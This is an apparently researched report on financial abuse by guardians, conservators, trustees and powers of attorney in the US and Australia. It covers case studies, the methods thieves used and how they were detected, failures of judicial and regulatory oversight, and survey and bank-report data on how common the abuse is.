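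Laird and her father shared the proceeds, though a court that appoints several relatives may hope they will monitor one another. Tirole's model describes this kind of side deal between monitor and thief. Neither needed much skill. The purchases would have stood out to anyone who read an honest list of spending for a woman in a nursing home.

In southern New Jersey, a ring of people who worked with older clients used powers of attorney to steal from them. Barbara Lieberman was a lawyer who specialised in elder law, and Jan Van Holt owned A Better Choice, a company offering in-home care and "legal financial planning." With Van Holt's sister, Sondra Steen, they stole over $2.7 million from 12 clients between 2003 and 2012, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office. BreakingAC, a local outlet, puts the total at nearly $3.9 million from 10 clients, with individual losses ranging from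 about $10,000 to about $830,000.

The victims had substantial assets and usually no immediate family to take the defendants to court. According to the state's account when it brought charges in 2014, quoted in WOBM's *Lawyer, Owner Charged in Senior Citizen Scheme*, the defendants forged a power of attorney or obtained one on false pretences, then added their own names to the client's bank accounts or moved the money into new accounts they controlled. To a bank, both steps look like what an agent is entitled to do.

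The ring included William Price, a caseworker for the county's Adult Protective Services, which investigates the abuse of vulnerable adults. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office reported that he stole $125,000 from an elderly couple he met through that work. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Lieberman pleaded guilty to money laundering, forfeited $3 million and her law licence, and received a ten-year sentence. Steen also received ten years, and Van Holt received twelve.

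The far larger trust case involved the Center for Special Needs Trust Administration, a Florida nonprofit that managed about $200 million in more than 2,100 trusts. Many of its beneficiaries were children or disabled adults, so the case is better evidence about trustees than about old age. A special needs trust holds a disabled person's money, often from an injury settlement, in a way that lets that person keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A nonprofit may pool these trusts for investment, but it must keep a separate account for each person.

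The US Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that in June 2009 the Center's co-founder, Leo Govoni, had it lend $2.5 million of pooled client money to Boston Finance Group, a company he controlled. Prosecutors say the loan grew to $15 million by the end of that year and to $100 million by January 2012. They allege that staff swept "excess" cash, meaning anything beyond a few months of a person's regular expenses, out of client accounts and sent most of it to the company. The money then allegedly paid for real estate, a private jet, a brewery and Govoni's debts.

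Prosecutors say that the Center meanwhile mailed clients annual statements showing balances that no longer existed. Staff used new clients' deposits to pay the bills of clients whose money was gone. The interest on the loan was also paid partly with the Center's own money. In May 2020, about $143,565 went from the Center to Boston Finance Group through an accounting firm that Govoni partly owned. Boston Finance Group had only about $96,000 in its account the day before. Five days later, the same sum returned to the Center as a check marked "Interest Payment."

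Govoni and his accountant, John Witeck, have pleaded not guilty. Their trial is tentatively set for May 2027, according to the latest schedule on the Justice Department's page for *United States v. Govoni et al*. In a separate civil proceeding, a bankruptcy judge found Govoni liable for $122 million in January 2025, according to *The Collapsing World of a Non Profit Fiduciary*, a blog post by the law firm Hammerle.

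### The methods

The same few methods recur across these cases, and each leaves evidence in a different place. The table separates proven cases from those awaiting trial.

| Method | Proven | Alleged | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to oneself, hidden or unexplained | Laird; an Iowa accountant's 21 checks | Oveross | Statements sent directly by the bank |
| New or second accounts | The New Jersey ring | Oveross | A request to banks for every account in the client's name |
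| Loans to oneself or one's own business | A Texas man who was his father's guardian | Govoni | The borrower's ownership, and whether repayments arrive |
| False balances | The North Carolina lawyer | Oveross; Govoni | The bank's own figure for the same date |
| One client's money used to cover another's loss | The D.C. secretary | Oveross; Govoni | A count of all the fiduciary's clients on one day |
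| Inflated fees | The Alaska agency; a New York lawyer | | Comparison with what others charge |

A fiduciary can hide missing money simply by overstating the account balance. The North Carolina lawyer in GAO's study certified to the court that his client had $356,142 in the bank when the account held $21,792, a discrepancy that one call to the bank would have revealed.

Auditors call it lapping when someone uses one client's money to cover another's loss. A call to the bank about a single client can miss it. Suppose a professional holds $100,000 for each of ten clients and has stolen $150,000 in all. If a judge asks about any one client, the professional can move money in beforehand, and the bank will truthfully confirm a balance of $100,000. Only someone who checks all ten accounts on the same day will find $850,000 instead of $1 million. Courts usually review conservatorships one at a time,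 on the anniversary of each appointment, which gives the professional months to prepare. In a small example, the secretary in GAO's Washington, D.C. case moved $3,000 from one client to another, apparently to hide an earlier theft.

Loans are attractive to a dishonest fiduciary because they don't reduce the total assets shown in the accounting. A gift lowers the total, but a loan replaces the cash with an asset called "loan receivable." The reader has to ask who the borrower is and whether he is paying. In GAO's study, a Texas son wrote himself $201,483 in promissory notes from his father's estate within two years, along with $32,130 in "business loans."

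Inflated fees are the hardest method to prove, because the payment appears openly in the accounting and the service may be real. The Alaska agency that later went bankrupt, acting as a veteran's court-appointed conservator, bought him mental health support at a price 1,500 percent higher than necessary and let several staff members bill for the same service. His $90,000 inheritance was almost gone within three years. In New York, a lawyer persuaded a 92-year-old client with significant memory loss to revoke her trust, which earned him nearly $74,000 in commissions and fees, and then convinced a court that she had done it voluntarily. The court objected only when he asked for another $27,000 to end the guardianship. Much overcharging probably never leads to a finding of liability, since a judge must first decide what a fair price would have been.

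### How the thefts came to light

Relatives with money at stake exposed the alleged thefts from Elbert. Her nephew had a share of an inheritance to recover and could afford to sue, but he sued after she had died, too late to help with her care. Families of the Florida Center's clients had less success. FOX 13's *Parents hope for answers about missing $250K* reports that one couple had worried about their account for some time before they saw the records and found about $250,000 missing.

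Govoni's daughter was a vice president at the Center until she resigned in April 2022. According to the Center's bankruptcy filings, as cited in a lawsuit described in *Class Action Alleges More Than $100M in Special Needs Trust Assets Misappropriated*, the organisation first learned of the missing money after she left. By then the loan had been overdue for more than five years. An internal investigation found no record that anyone had approved it, FOX 13 reported in *Special needs trust fund company files for bankruptcy*. Prosecutors say that the board members, who should have asked about it, were Govoni's friends and associates.

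A temporary worker in a California county's public guardian's office admitted stealing $90,000 by cashing clients' pension and Social Security checks. She testified that a colleague with 22 years in the office had taught her how and taken half the money. Prosecutors never charged the colleague with those thefts because her name was on none of the checks, but the investigation widened, and a jury later convicted her of bribery and of stealing from clients in other ways. Nobody audited the accounts of the office's hundreds of other clients.

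Official reviews found some thefts but did not always prevent further losses. In December 1996 the Alaska court asked a visitor, an investigator who reports to the judge, to examine the veteran's finances, and she described the charges as "unheard of." The veteran moved to a different company, but the first agency kept its other clients. The theft and mismanagement that GAO reports there mostly date from about 1998 to 2002, after her warning. In Arizona, a niece's own lawyer listed her improper loans and gifts to her children in two annual accountings filed with the court. The judge had this evidence on file while the losses continued, and they reached $235,561.

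Bankruptcy produced the fullest picture in both the Alaska and Florida cases. A bankruptcy trustee is an outsider who takes over the whole organisation and can examine every client's account together, which is necessary to detect lapping. Michael Goldberg, the Florida Center's trustee, reported in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Motion to Approve (I) Wind-Down and Termination of Operations* (Goldberg, 2024) that about 1,520 of the Center's 2,028 trust accounts had lost some money. By then more than $100 million was missing.

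Some abuse was discovered by chance. A Kansas social worker and his wife, a nurse, abused mentally ill residents of their group home for almost two decades while he controlled one woman's money as her guardian and conservator. Children on a passing school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm, and an investigation followed. The sentencing judge was convinced that the home would still be open if the children had not seen them.

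### What chosen cases cannot show

A single case can prove that a safeguard can fail. If a judge approved an accounting with an empty check-number column, then a rule requiring check numbers does not guarantee that anyone looks at them, whatever a jury decides about Oveross. Twenty cases can show that the same weakness exists in many states, but neither one case nor twenty can show how common theft is. GAO collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and Washington, D.C., but could not determine whether abuse was widespread because it found no organisation that counted guardianships or complaints against guardians.

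The three failure counts also don't show that these failures lead to theft, because GAO examined no honest guardianships for comparison. Courts failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 percent. If the same courts neglected 60 percent of all their guardianships, that rate would not link poor oversight to theft. Oversight might still matter a great deal, but showing that would require comparing supervised and unsupervised guardians.

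These cases also don't test the prediction that the thefts that do occur will be large. The thefts are large, but investigators and reporters chose them partly for that reason. Lawyers are prominent in GAO's sample for a similar reason, because the investigators were looking for professionals. An agent who takes $200 a month from his aunt's account for six years is unlikely to appear in any collection of this kind.

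Case reports also give a biased picture of how thefts are discovered, because they include only the thefts that someone detected. In a hypothetical county with 100 thefts, the court audits five of the affected accounts and catches four of the thieves, while relatives notice 20 of the other 95 thefts. The audits catch 80 percent of the thefts they examine and the relatives about 21 percent. But a reporter who collects the 24 known cases will find that relatives uncovered five times as many as auditors did, and may conclude that audits hardly work. Audits may account for few of the real cases only because courts seldom conduct them.

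Much of the detail also comes from prosecutors, who write announcements to explain why a case deserved their attention. A guilty plea or verdict settles the charges but not every claim in the press release, and the two totals for the New Jersey ring differ by more than $1 million. No criminal court has yet tested the allegations against Oveross and Govoni.

The least supervised fiduciaries appear in the fewest reported cases. Investigators can pull the court file on a conservatorship. *Trust Litigation* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, explains that researchers can find will disputes in probate courts, but a trust is a private document and disputes over it can go to several kinds of court. A power of attorney usually leaves no public record unless someone sues or the police become involved. The shortage of reported cases against trustees and agents is therefore weak evidence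 that they steal less than conservators do.

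## Case reports: judges and regulators who let it happen

Prosecutors allege that Oveross hid payments to himself from a judge by leaving them out of the accounting. Yvonne Murphy in New York openly paid her own home care company with her clients' money, and Angelique Friend in California openly paid her husband's. Judges who knew this let it continue for years.

### A guardian who hired her own company

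In January 2006 Murphy founded Beacon Eldercare, which supplied home health aides in Queens. Four months later she took the one-day course that New York requires of guardians. By 2015 judges were giving her dozens of appointments a year, and over a decade she controlled the money and health care of more than 100 people, according to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation.

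New York law bars a guardian from providing health care to a protected person, directly or indirectly, unless the court finds that nobody else is available or willing. ProPublica checked three years of Beacon's client lists, made public in a lawsuit, and found at least 20 cases in which Murphy referred a protected person to her own company. She was the person's guardian in 12 of them. In the other eight she was a court-appointed care manager, a fiduciary role without explicit conflict-of-interest rules. Beacon took in $1.5 million from protected persons in those three years, about a quarter of its income. Murphy worked in the system for more than 15 years, so the full count is almost certainly higher.

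One of these clients was Martin Chorost, who was 63 when a judge appointed Murphy as his guardian in late 2011. He had dementia and diabetes, and his assets exceeded $800,000. Murphy paid Beacon between $80,000 and $100,000 a year from his accounts, on top of her guardianship fees. In June 2015 the court examiner, whose job is to review guardians' reports, wrote that her two roles created a potential conflict of interest. A clerk underlined "conflict of interest" and drew a star in the margin.

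Justice Lee Mayersohn responded by ordering a health care provider to assess whether Beacon's services were appropriate, and the provider concluded that they were. But that did not make Murphy a suitable person to choose the aides and check their bills. The law required a finding that nobody else was available, and the file contains none. By the time Chorost died in April 2019, Murphy had moved $417,697, more than half his savings, to her company. Beacon then billed his estate for another $50,890.

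Mayersohn had heard the same objection a year earlier. The daughter of Thomas Burns, a 90-year-old pastor with dementia, complained about the conflict through her lawyer, and a member of Burns's congregation suggested that the judge have Beacon investigated. Burns paid Beacon more than $120,000 over two years, and nothing in the case file shows that the judge considered the conflict. After the 2015 conference on Chorost's case, Mayersohn appointed Murphy to 11 more guardianships.

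In neighbouring Nassau County that year, Murphy asked Judge Gary Knobel to approve $20,656 for six weeks of Beacon aides for a blind 19-year-old with severe cognitive impairments. Knobel approved it but wrote that any future request must disclose what Murphy herself earned from Beacon's services. The payments to Beacon stopped. This was only one case, and Murphy may have had other reasons for stopping. But Mayersohn also knew that Murphy ran Beacon, and under Mayersohn the payments continued. The difference may be that Knobel asked for a figure, which he could then have questioned.

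Murphy's work as a care manager could cost clients just as much. Alvaro Guevara, a 74-year-old with about $305,000 left from a legal settlement, told Judge Bernice Siegal in 2015 that he wanted somebody honest. Siegal appointed Murphy, who brought in Beacon at about $7,500 a month. By January 2018, Guevara had about $50,000 left. His guardians wanted to send him back to Colombia, where the money would last longer and he could live with family, but he refused after Beacon's representatives advised him to apply for public assistance instead. One guardian complained to the court that the advice was irresponsible. A month later, Siegal issued an order naming "Beacon Eldercare" as the care manager instead of Murphy. Beacon received about $180,000 of Guevara's money in all.

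In 2016 Murphy became guardian of Theresa Hastings, a Manhattan woman with a much larger estate, and then failed to file the required reports. Judges still approved her requests to sell property, including four Harlem brownstones. A company controlled by one of Beacon's business associates bought the brownstones for about $3 million and resold them within months for nearly $8 million. The associate also lent Murphy $200,000, which he said she never repaid. An examiner reported serious failings in December 2019, but Justice Carol Sharpe did not rule until July 2024. She found that Murphy had violated her duty "in ways that shock the conscience", barred her from serving as a guardian and removed her from all her cases. By the time of the ruling, Murphy's own lawyers could not find her. She had denied wrongdoing in court records.

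### A conservator who hired her husband's company

Friend was one of the main private conservators in Ventura County, northwest of Los Angeles. She often hired David Esquibias as her lawyer. In 2019, the year they married, he founded Townsgate In-Home Services, and she began hiring it to care for her clients. Between 2019 and 2025, the couple received about $3 million from clients in the six cases covered in CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company*. About $2.7 million of it went to Townsgate.

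California's court rules forbid a conservator to hire relatives when other options are reasonably available. If she does hire one, she must fully disclose the relationship, the terms must be in the client's best interest compared with what independent providers offer, and the relative must work competently under her supervision. When one family challenged the use of Townsgate in 2022, Judge Roger Lund said he understood that it charged market rates or slightly less, and that this was "sufficient for the Court."

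The cost of care depends on the number of hours as well as the hourly rate, and a conservator whose husband sells the care has a reason to buy too many hours. Mary Jane Vind, another of Friend's clients, paid Townsgate about $25,000 a month for 16 months, and her bill fell to $7,500 a month when Friend moved her to a nursing home. If the $25,000 bought round-the-clock care, it came to about $35 an hour. A 10% discount on the usual rate would have saved Vind about $2,800 a month, while staying at home cost her an extra $17,500. Home care can be worth that much to someone. Molly Cooper paid Townsgate nearly $680,000, and her son was happy that she lived out her last days at home, although he did not know of the connection between Friend and the company.

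Lund sometimes raised concerns and then dropped them. Grace Brown, who had $1.1 million when her conservatorship began, paid Townsgate $873,000 between 2020 and 2023. In a tentative ruling in January 2024, Lund wrote that Friend had paid at least $583,000 of this without prior approval, and that he wanted to discuss making her reimburse Brown. After the hearing he approved the charges. His reasons are unknown because Ventura County stopped requiring transcripts of probate hearings in 2022. He did not mention Townsgate by name in any of his final orders in the six cases.

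Friend says she disclosed the relationship, obtained the court's approval and broke no law. CalMatters found at least two cases in which she had not told the court that her husband owned the company. The couple also told a court that she had no position at Townsgate, although she had signed a state licensing form agreeing to represent it during operating hours. She describes her help there as informal and unpaid.

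### What the next judge did

In autumn 2025, weeks after CalMatters sent questions to the court, the presiding judge moved Lund to family court. On 20 January 2026, Lund's successor, Gilbert Romero, also approved some of Esquibias's legal fees. Romero reopened that decision on his own initiative nearly three weeks after CalMatters published its investigation.

His reasoning appears in Ventura County Superior Court's *In the Matter of Meribeth Geauque Anderson* (2026). Friend had disclosed the marriage but produced no evidence that her husband's terms were better for the client than another lawyer's. Romero had earlier allowed the conservator responsible for Anderson's personal care to waive the conflict. He now concluded that only the conservator of the estate could waive it, and that Friend, who held that role, could not waive a conflict she had created. He also noted that a state statute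 allows a conservator's spouse to be paid for legal work only if the judge specifically finds that it benefits the client. Nobody had raised that statute before he approved the fees.

After a hearing on 23 March, Romero ruled that Friend had violated court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her attorney (CalMatters, 2026). He ordered her to stop using Esquibias and Townsgate, blocked the legal fees in those cases, and suspended her as trustee of a family trust that had paid Townsgate $1.1 million. In that dispute, Ventura County Superior Court's *In re the Mettler Revocable Living Trust Dated June 14 2004* (2026) presumes that the payments were a breach of duty, so Friend has to prove that the arrangement was fair. Romero scheduled a hearing in May on Townsgate's charges in one conservatorship and another in July on the trust.

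He could not reopen approvals that Lund had signed, which probably cover most of the $2.7 million. Friend objects that it is unfair to apply a new view to arrangements a court had already approved. She has a point, since a conservator who makes full disclosure should be able to rely on the judge's approval, but the client bears the cost if that approval was careless.

### A judge married to a guardian

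Martin Colin, a probate judge in Palm Beach County, Florida, was married to Elizabeth Savitt, a professional guardian. He did not hear her cases, but he was well connected to the judges who did. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation*, which draws on reporting by the Palm Beach Post, Savitt double-billed clients' estates and was accused of stealing over $400,000 from one client. The newspaper found that clients' money had gone into the couple's household. The chief judge then removed Colin from probate work, and the court began rotating judges and assigning professional guardians at random.

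Judges usually deal with a conflict like Colin's by stepping aside. That works when the replacement has no ties to the judge, but any colleague of Colin's who cut Savitt's fees would have been reducing his household income. Court files are unlikely to show whether a colleague was ever lenient with her for that reason.

### A regulator that relies on self-reporting

Ventura had a second monitor, the state agency that licensed Friend. California created this agency, the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, after a 2005 Los Angeles Times series exposed self-dealing by conservators and the failure of judges to stop it. The reporters reviewed more than 2,400 cases, according to *Broken trust*, a campaigner's newsletter (Kornicki, 2026). Legislators passed the law creating the bureau in 2006, and it opened the next year. It licenses professionals who manage the affairs of two or more unrelated people,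 including trustees and agents under powers of attorney, whom no court routinely supervises.

The bureau relies mainly on licensees to report on themselves. Each must file an annual statement saying whether a court has removed them for cause, or whether they have resigned or settled after a complaint. CalMatters' *‘A false front’* calls this an honor system and gives the example of Leyla Zabih, a Bay Area conservator. In 2020 she agreed to resign after a client's family objected to her spending, and the family agreed not to report her to the bureau. The bureau's rules forbid such agreements, but Judge Susanne Fenstermacher approved this one. In her next annual statement, Zabih answered "no" when asked whether she had resigned or settled. She later broke the agreement by not filing her final accounting. The family then asked the judge to report her, but Fenstermacher crossed out the paragraph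 of the order that dealt with the request. The bureau eventually cited Zabih for late statements and an expired licence, but not for the false answers.

The public would also have learned little from honest answers. The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the public see whether a licensee has ever been removed for cause or resigned after a complaint, but keeps the circumstances and case numbers confidential. In 2023 the Legislature tightened these restrictions at the bureau's request. If Lorna's daughter were checking a professional before her mother signed a trust, she could learn that he had once resigned after a complaint, but not why or where to find the file. A judge can ask for the whole file, though much of it is what the fiduciary chose to report.

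Court findings would be a better source. California's *Assembly Bill No. 1194* (2021) requires a judge who suspends, removes or fines a professional fiduciary to report it to the state's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, but only once the Legislature funds the requirement, which it has not done. The same law requires the bureau, with or without new funding, to investigate every complaint and revoke the licence of any fiduciary who wilfully abuses an older client. In its *Sunset Review Report 2023* (2023), the bureau estimated that it would need another $371,000 a year for staff to do this work, on a budget of about $1 million. It planned to raise licence fees but worried that a large increase would drive fiduciaries out of the profession. Because the bureau depends on those fees for income, it has a reason to avoid losing licensees.

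By April 2026, California's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau had one employee and nearly 900 licensees. It received 174 complaints in 2025 and had revoked five licences since 2022. Serious disciplinary cases took more than two years on average. The bureau had no chief from August 2024 until Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Nicole Dragoo in July 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). Its 2023 report includes a survey from before 2019 in which none of the 19 respondents said that staff had resolved their complaint. The sample was small, and unhappy people are more likely to respond. The bureau suggested that respondents had misunderstood its powers.

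Donna Bogdanovich's case shows the harm those delays did. Complaints about her began within months of her getting a licence. In 2018 somebody warned that she was moving money between client accounts, but the bureau closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. It fined her for withholding records, but until 2023 it could not revoke a licence for refusing to cooperate. Her thefts came to light after a victim went to the Los Angeles police in 2022. After her arrest a court suspended her licence, but this did not end her appointments. The bureau's records still listed her as managing 24 cases and $2.8 million while she was in jail. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $1.1 million from her clients.

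The courts and the bureau each leave some of the oversight to the other. When CalMatters asked about Friend, a bureau spokesperson replied that the court was "in a better position" to judge whether her services were in the client's interest. Friend cited the bureau's yearly renewal of her licence as evidence that she had done nothing wrong. The bureau was created because judges were failing to stop self-dealing, so sending the question back to a judge defeated much of its purpose.

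### Why monitors went along

Five mechanisms recur in these cases, and most of the monitors were subject to more than one.

A judge who repeatedly appoints the same guardian shares responsibility for that guardian's record. If he rules that one of the guardian's arrangements was improper, he has to question every earlier case in which he approved it. In a tentative ruling in March 2024, Lund told Friend to stop using Townsgate for one client, but in June 2025 he appointed her conservator of a woman with more than $3 million. Guardians also benefit from the relationship. Murphy listed judges by name on Beacon's website, including Mayersohn and Knobel.

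Social ties can influence oversight even when nobody discusses a case. Esquibias told Romero that courthouse colleagues had celebrated his relationship with Friend and attended their wedding, and a retired judge signed the marriage licence. Robert Baskin's law firm represented at least two clients who paid Townsgate, and his family trust lent Friend $1 million in 2018. Baskin said he saw no conflict in hiring Townsgate and declined to discuss the loan. The records contain no objection to the arrangement from any client's lawyer. When the presiding judge reassigned Lund, a group of lawyers sent him a letter asking him to reconsider, which Esquibias was the first to sign.

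A shortage of willing guardians makes it harder for courts to remove a bad one. Paul Kormanik, an Ohio guardian with more than 400 clients, pleaded guilty to theft and tampering with records. The National Center for State Courts found that Ohio courts then struggled to find new guardians for his clients because the state had no public guardian programme. Murphy's lawyer cited the shortage in her defence, arguing that punishing her would discourage other professionals from serving.

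Heavy caseloads limit how closely judges can examine each case. In New York City, just over a dozen judges oversee the guardianships of 17,411 people. If there are 13 judges, each is responsible for about 1,340 people. A judge who spent 1,900 hours a year on these cases alone would have less than an hour and a half for each person. Nina Kohn, a guardianship expert at Syracuse University, told ProPublica that the easiest way to cut the workload is "not to look for problems" and the second easiest is to ignore them.

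When several monitors share responsibility, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. In Texas, the state's guardianship commission put professional guardian Eric Watts on probation over a client's unpaid nursing home bills, and he eventually lost his licence. His cases went to his wife, also a professional guardian. Relatives complained to a county judge about her too, without result, until her licence expired and the commission refused to renew it. Colleagues may also hesitate to report one another. The National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018) records that the national body that certifies guardians received only eight complaints about its 1,301 members in 2017.

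### Lack of money or favouritism?

New York's court system blames structural problems, chiefly too few qualified guardians, and says it cannot solve them without the other branches of government. In 2024 the state legislature rejected a request for $5 million to expand the pool of guardians, which supports this explanation. The table compares facts from these cases with that explanation and with the rival one, that judges favoured people they knew.

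| Fact | Lack of money or people | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| New York examiners take years to review reports | Fits well | Does not explain it |
| Romero first approved fees without considering the statute | Fits well | Fits poorly, since he reversed himself |
| Mayersohn gave Murphy 11 more cases | Fits if few others would take them | Fits |
| Lund raised objections to Townsgate, then approved the payments | Fits poorly | Fits, as does reluctance to admit a mistake |
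| Fenstermacher crossed out the request to report Zabih | Fits poorly | Fits, as does sympathy |
| Clients' money reached Colin's household | Does not explain it | Fits well |

Lack of money explains why judges miss problems, but it is a much weaker explanation for how they responded after an examiner or a relative reported a problem in writing. Knobel's disclosure order took one sentence, and Fenstermacher would have had slightly less work if she had left her paragraph alone.

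The shortage of guardians also doesn't explain these cases well. Guardians are hardest to find for people who cannot pay, but Chorost had more than $800,000 and Brown had $1.1 million. Even if no one could have replaced Murphy, the judges could have kept her and told her to hire another home care company. When Romero objected in Ventura, Friend replaced Townsgate and found a new lawyer.

Self-dealing may have been an unofficial way to pay guardians. Murphy collected nearly $6,700 in guardianship fees from Burns over two years, while her company, Beacon, received more than $120,000. If judges thought that professionals would leave without the side business, they had a reason to tolerate it. Most of Beacon's revenue presumably went on aides' wages, so the subsidy was smaller than the total payments. Funding the system this way was also unfair, because the clients who paid for it were those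 who had savings and needed home care.

Favouritism is not proven either. Neither ProPublica nor CalMatters reports that anyone paid a judge, and Mayersohn and Lund declined to explain their decisions. Habit or embarrassment could also explain the orders. Like GAO's 20 cases, these cases cannot show how common the problem is.

Some of the bureau's failures were due to a lack of money, which left it with too few staff to investigate many complaints. But the bureau itself asked the Legislature for the restrictions on its public records, and the governor took almost two years to fill its top position.

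A study could separate the explanations by comparing how one judge treats a familiar professional and an unfamiliar one whose files contain the same problem. California has commissioned a review of conservatorships under a 2021 law. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, originally had to report by January 2024 and now has until 1 January 2027. Researchers are reading at least 2,000 case files, according to CEJC's *Conservatorship Study*, from an elder justice coalition. The 2021 law required them to count cases with professional conservators separately, but it did not require them to compare individual judges or track repeat appointments.

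## Surveys and official counts: how common the abuse is

Nobody knows how many guardians in the United States abuse the people in their care. Calculating a rate requires counts of both abusive guardians and all guardians, and most states have neither. GAO could not answer the question in 2010, and when it tried again for *Elder Abuse* (2016), court officials in six states could not give it reliable figures, partly because records of the ages of people under guardianship were incomplete.

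A more thorough search began in 2021, when Senators Elizabeth Warren and Robert Casey asked the federal government what data it had on abuse by guardians. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, hired four researchers to find out. *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives a best estimate of about 1.3 million adult guardianship cases under court review, based on varying reports from selected states. Respondents from at least 14 states said their courts could readily count their own cases, but none of the state experts could give the prevalence of confirmed abuse.

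A court can learn of abuse from the guardian's own reports, from complaints, from Adult Protective Services or from a visitor it sends to the home. Teaster and colleagues found gaps in all of these routes. Guardians may not file reports, and courts may not read them. Most states have no formal process for complaints, and most courts have no visitors. Details of reported abuse usually stay in the individual case file, so a state would have to open its files one by one to count the reports. Courts often know how many accountings arrived late, but rarely how many guardians were removed for cause or criminally charged.

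In 2016 federal officials told GAO that a planned national database of state Adult Protective Services data would be able to help identify cases involving a guardian. By 2023 the database was running but still could not capture abuse by guardians.

Any count would also depend on the definition of abuse. Adult Protective Services may confirm neglect that no prosecutor would charge, and a guardian who files an inaccurate report may have broken a court rule without taking anything. If 1 percent of the 1.3 million cases involve abuse, that is 13,000 cases, and 10 percent would be 130,000. The available evidence cannot rule out either figure. The 1.3 million also includes younger adults with disabilities, so it is not the right denominator for older people.

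Some of the experts said that most of the potential fraud cases their states had investigated involved family guardians. That does not show that relatives steal more often than professionals. If relatives held three quarters of all guardianships and stole at the same rate as professionals, they would account for three quarters of the thefts.

### Asking older people

A survey can find abuse that never reached a court or an agency. Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, questioned a random sample of 4,156 New York State residents aged 60 or over. They found that 2.7 percent had experienced financial exploitation in the past year and 4.7 percent at some point in their lives. The 95 percent confidence interval for the one-year figure is about 2.3 to 3.3 percent.

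The 2.7 percent figure overstates abuse by fiduciaries in one respect, because it covers exploitation by anyone. It also includes cases in which someone in the household did not contribute enough to expenses, even if the older person could still afford necessities. But the survey covered only cognitively intact people living in the community. That would exclude Linda Laird's relative, who lived in a nursing home, and probably Lorna, who can no longer follow a bank statement.

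People excluded from the survey probably face a higher risk. Among those who qualified, people who needed help with at least one everyday task, such as shopping or handling money, were about 1.7 times as likely to report exploitation in the past year. Suppose that one older person in ten is too impaired to take part, and that 10 percent of this group are exploited each year. The overall rate would then be 3.4 percent, not far above the published figure, but the survey would have missed almost three victims in ten, including most of those whose money a conservator controls.

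The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Elder abuse in Australia* reports on a 2020 survey that asked 7,000 people aged 65 or over about abuse and powers of attorney. Just over half had granted an enduring power of attorney, which continues if the person loses capacity, and 70 percent of those with an active one had appointed a son or daughter. Thirteen percent of people with an active power reported some form of elder abuse, compared with 15 percent of those whose power was no longer active and 17 percent of those who had none.

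With roughly 3,000 people in each of the two main groups, the gap between 13 and 17 percent is unlikely to be chance, but it does not necessarily mean that signing the document protects people. The same survey found a larger gap for wills, with 14 percent of people who had one reporting abuse, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. A will transfers nothing until its maker dies, so it is hard to see how it could prevent much abuse before then. More likely, people who make wills differ from people who don't. Poorer people and those from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds were less likely to have either document.

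Family relationships probably matter too. Someone with a reliable daughter is more likely to appoint her, while someone whose son shouts at him and borrows money may decide not to appoint anybody. In that case the abuse would be the reason he has no document.

The survey also provides little information about agents who are managing money. "Active" meant only that the agent could use the power when needed. Most people who can complete a long questionnaire about their lives can probably still pay their own bills, so many of these agents may never have touched an account. The survey excluded people in residential aged care, and people with advanced dementia living at home are unlikely to have taken part, so it is weakest for the years when an agent has the most control.

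The 13 and 17 percent figures also combine every type of abuse. *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (Qu, Kaspiew and colleagues, 2021), the full report on the research, classifies abuse as financial, physical, sexual, psychological or neglect. A combined figure can hide a higher rate of theft in one group. For example, if 150 of 1,000 people without a power of attorney suffered only psychological abuse and 20 suffered only theft, while 100 of 1,000 people with one suffered only psychological abuse and 30 suffered only theft, the totals would be 17 and 13 percent, as in the survey, but theft would be 50 percent more common among people with a power of attorney. Nothing suggests that this is the true split, but the combined figures are compatible with it.

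### Suspicious transactions

Banks can report abuse that the victim has not noticed. US financial firms must report suspected crimes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and since 2013 the form has had a box for elder financial exploitation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019) examined a random sample of 1,051 of these reports filed between April 2013 and September 2017. About 7 percent involved a suspect whom the bank identified as a fiduciary, and those reports had the largest losses.

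| Suspect | Reports with a loss to the older person | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Family member | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

The categories overlap, since a son with a power of attorney is both a family member and a fiduciary. The dollar figures for fiduciaries also come from very few reports. Seven percent of the 1,051 reports is about 74, and the analysts calculated losses only from reports in which the older person bore the entire loss, 44 percent of the sample. If that share also held for fiduciaries, the $83,600 is an average of roughly 30 cases, and one or two very large thefts could have raised it substantially, so the median is safer to use.

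These losses are large, as the deterrence formula predicts for thefts by fiduciaries who have a career or bond to lose, but there are simpler explanations. A fiduciary can often reach all of a person's accounts, while a stranger has to persuade the victim to make each payment. Banks are also more likely to notice large withdrawals, and they don't have to report suspicious activity totaling less than $5,000.

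The 7 percent figure probably understates the share of suspects who were fiduciaries. About 14 percent of the reports did not say how the suspect was related to the older person, and a teller may not know that a nephew making a withdrawal holds a power of attorney. Withdrawals by an agent also look authorised, so banks have less reason to report them. Some error is in the other direction, because the analysts did not investigate the suspicions in the reports, and some suspects are presumably innocent. If the 7 percent applied to the 63,500 reports filed in 2017, about 4,400 would have involved a fiduciary.

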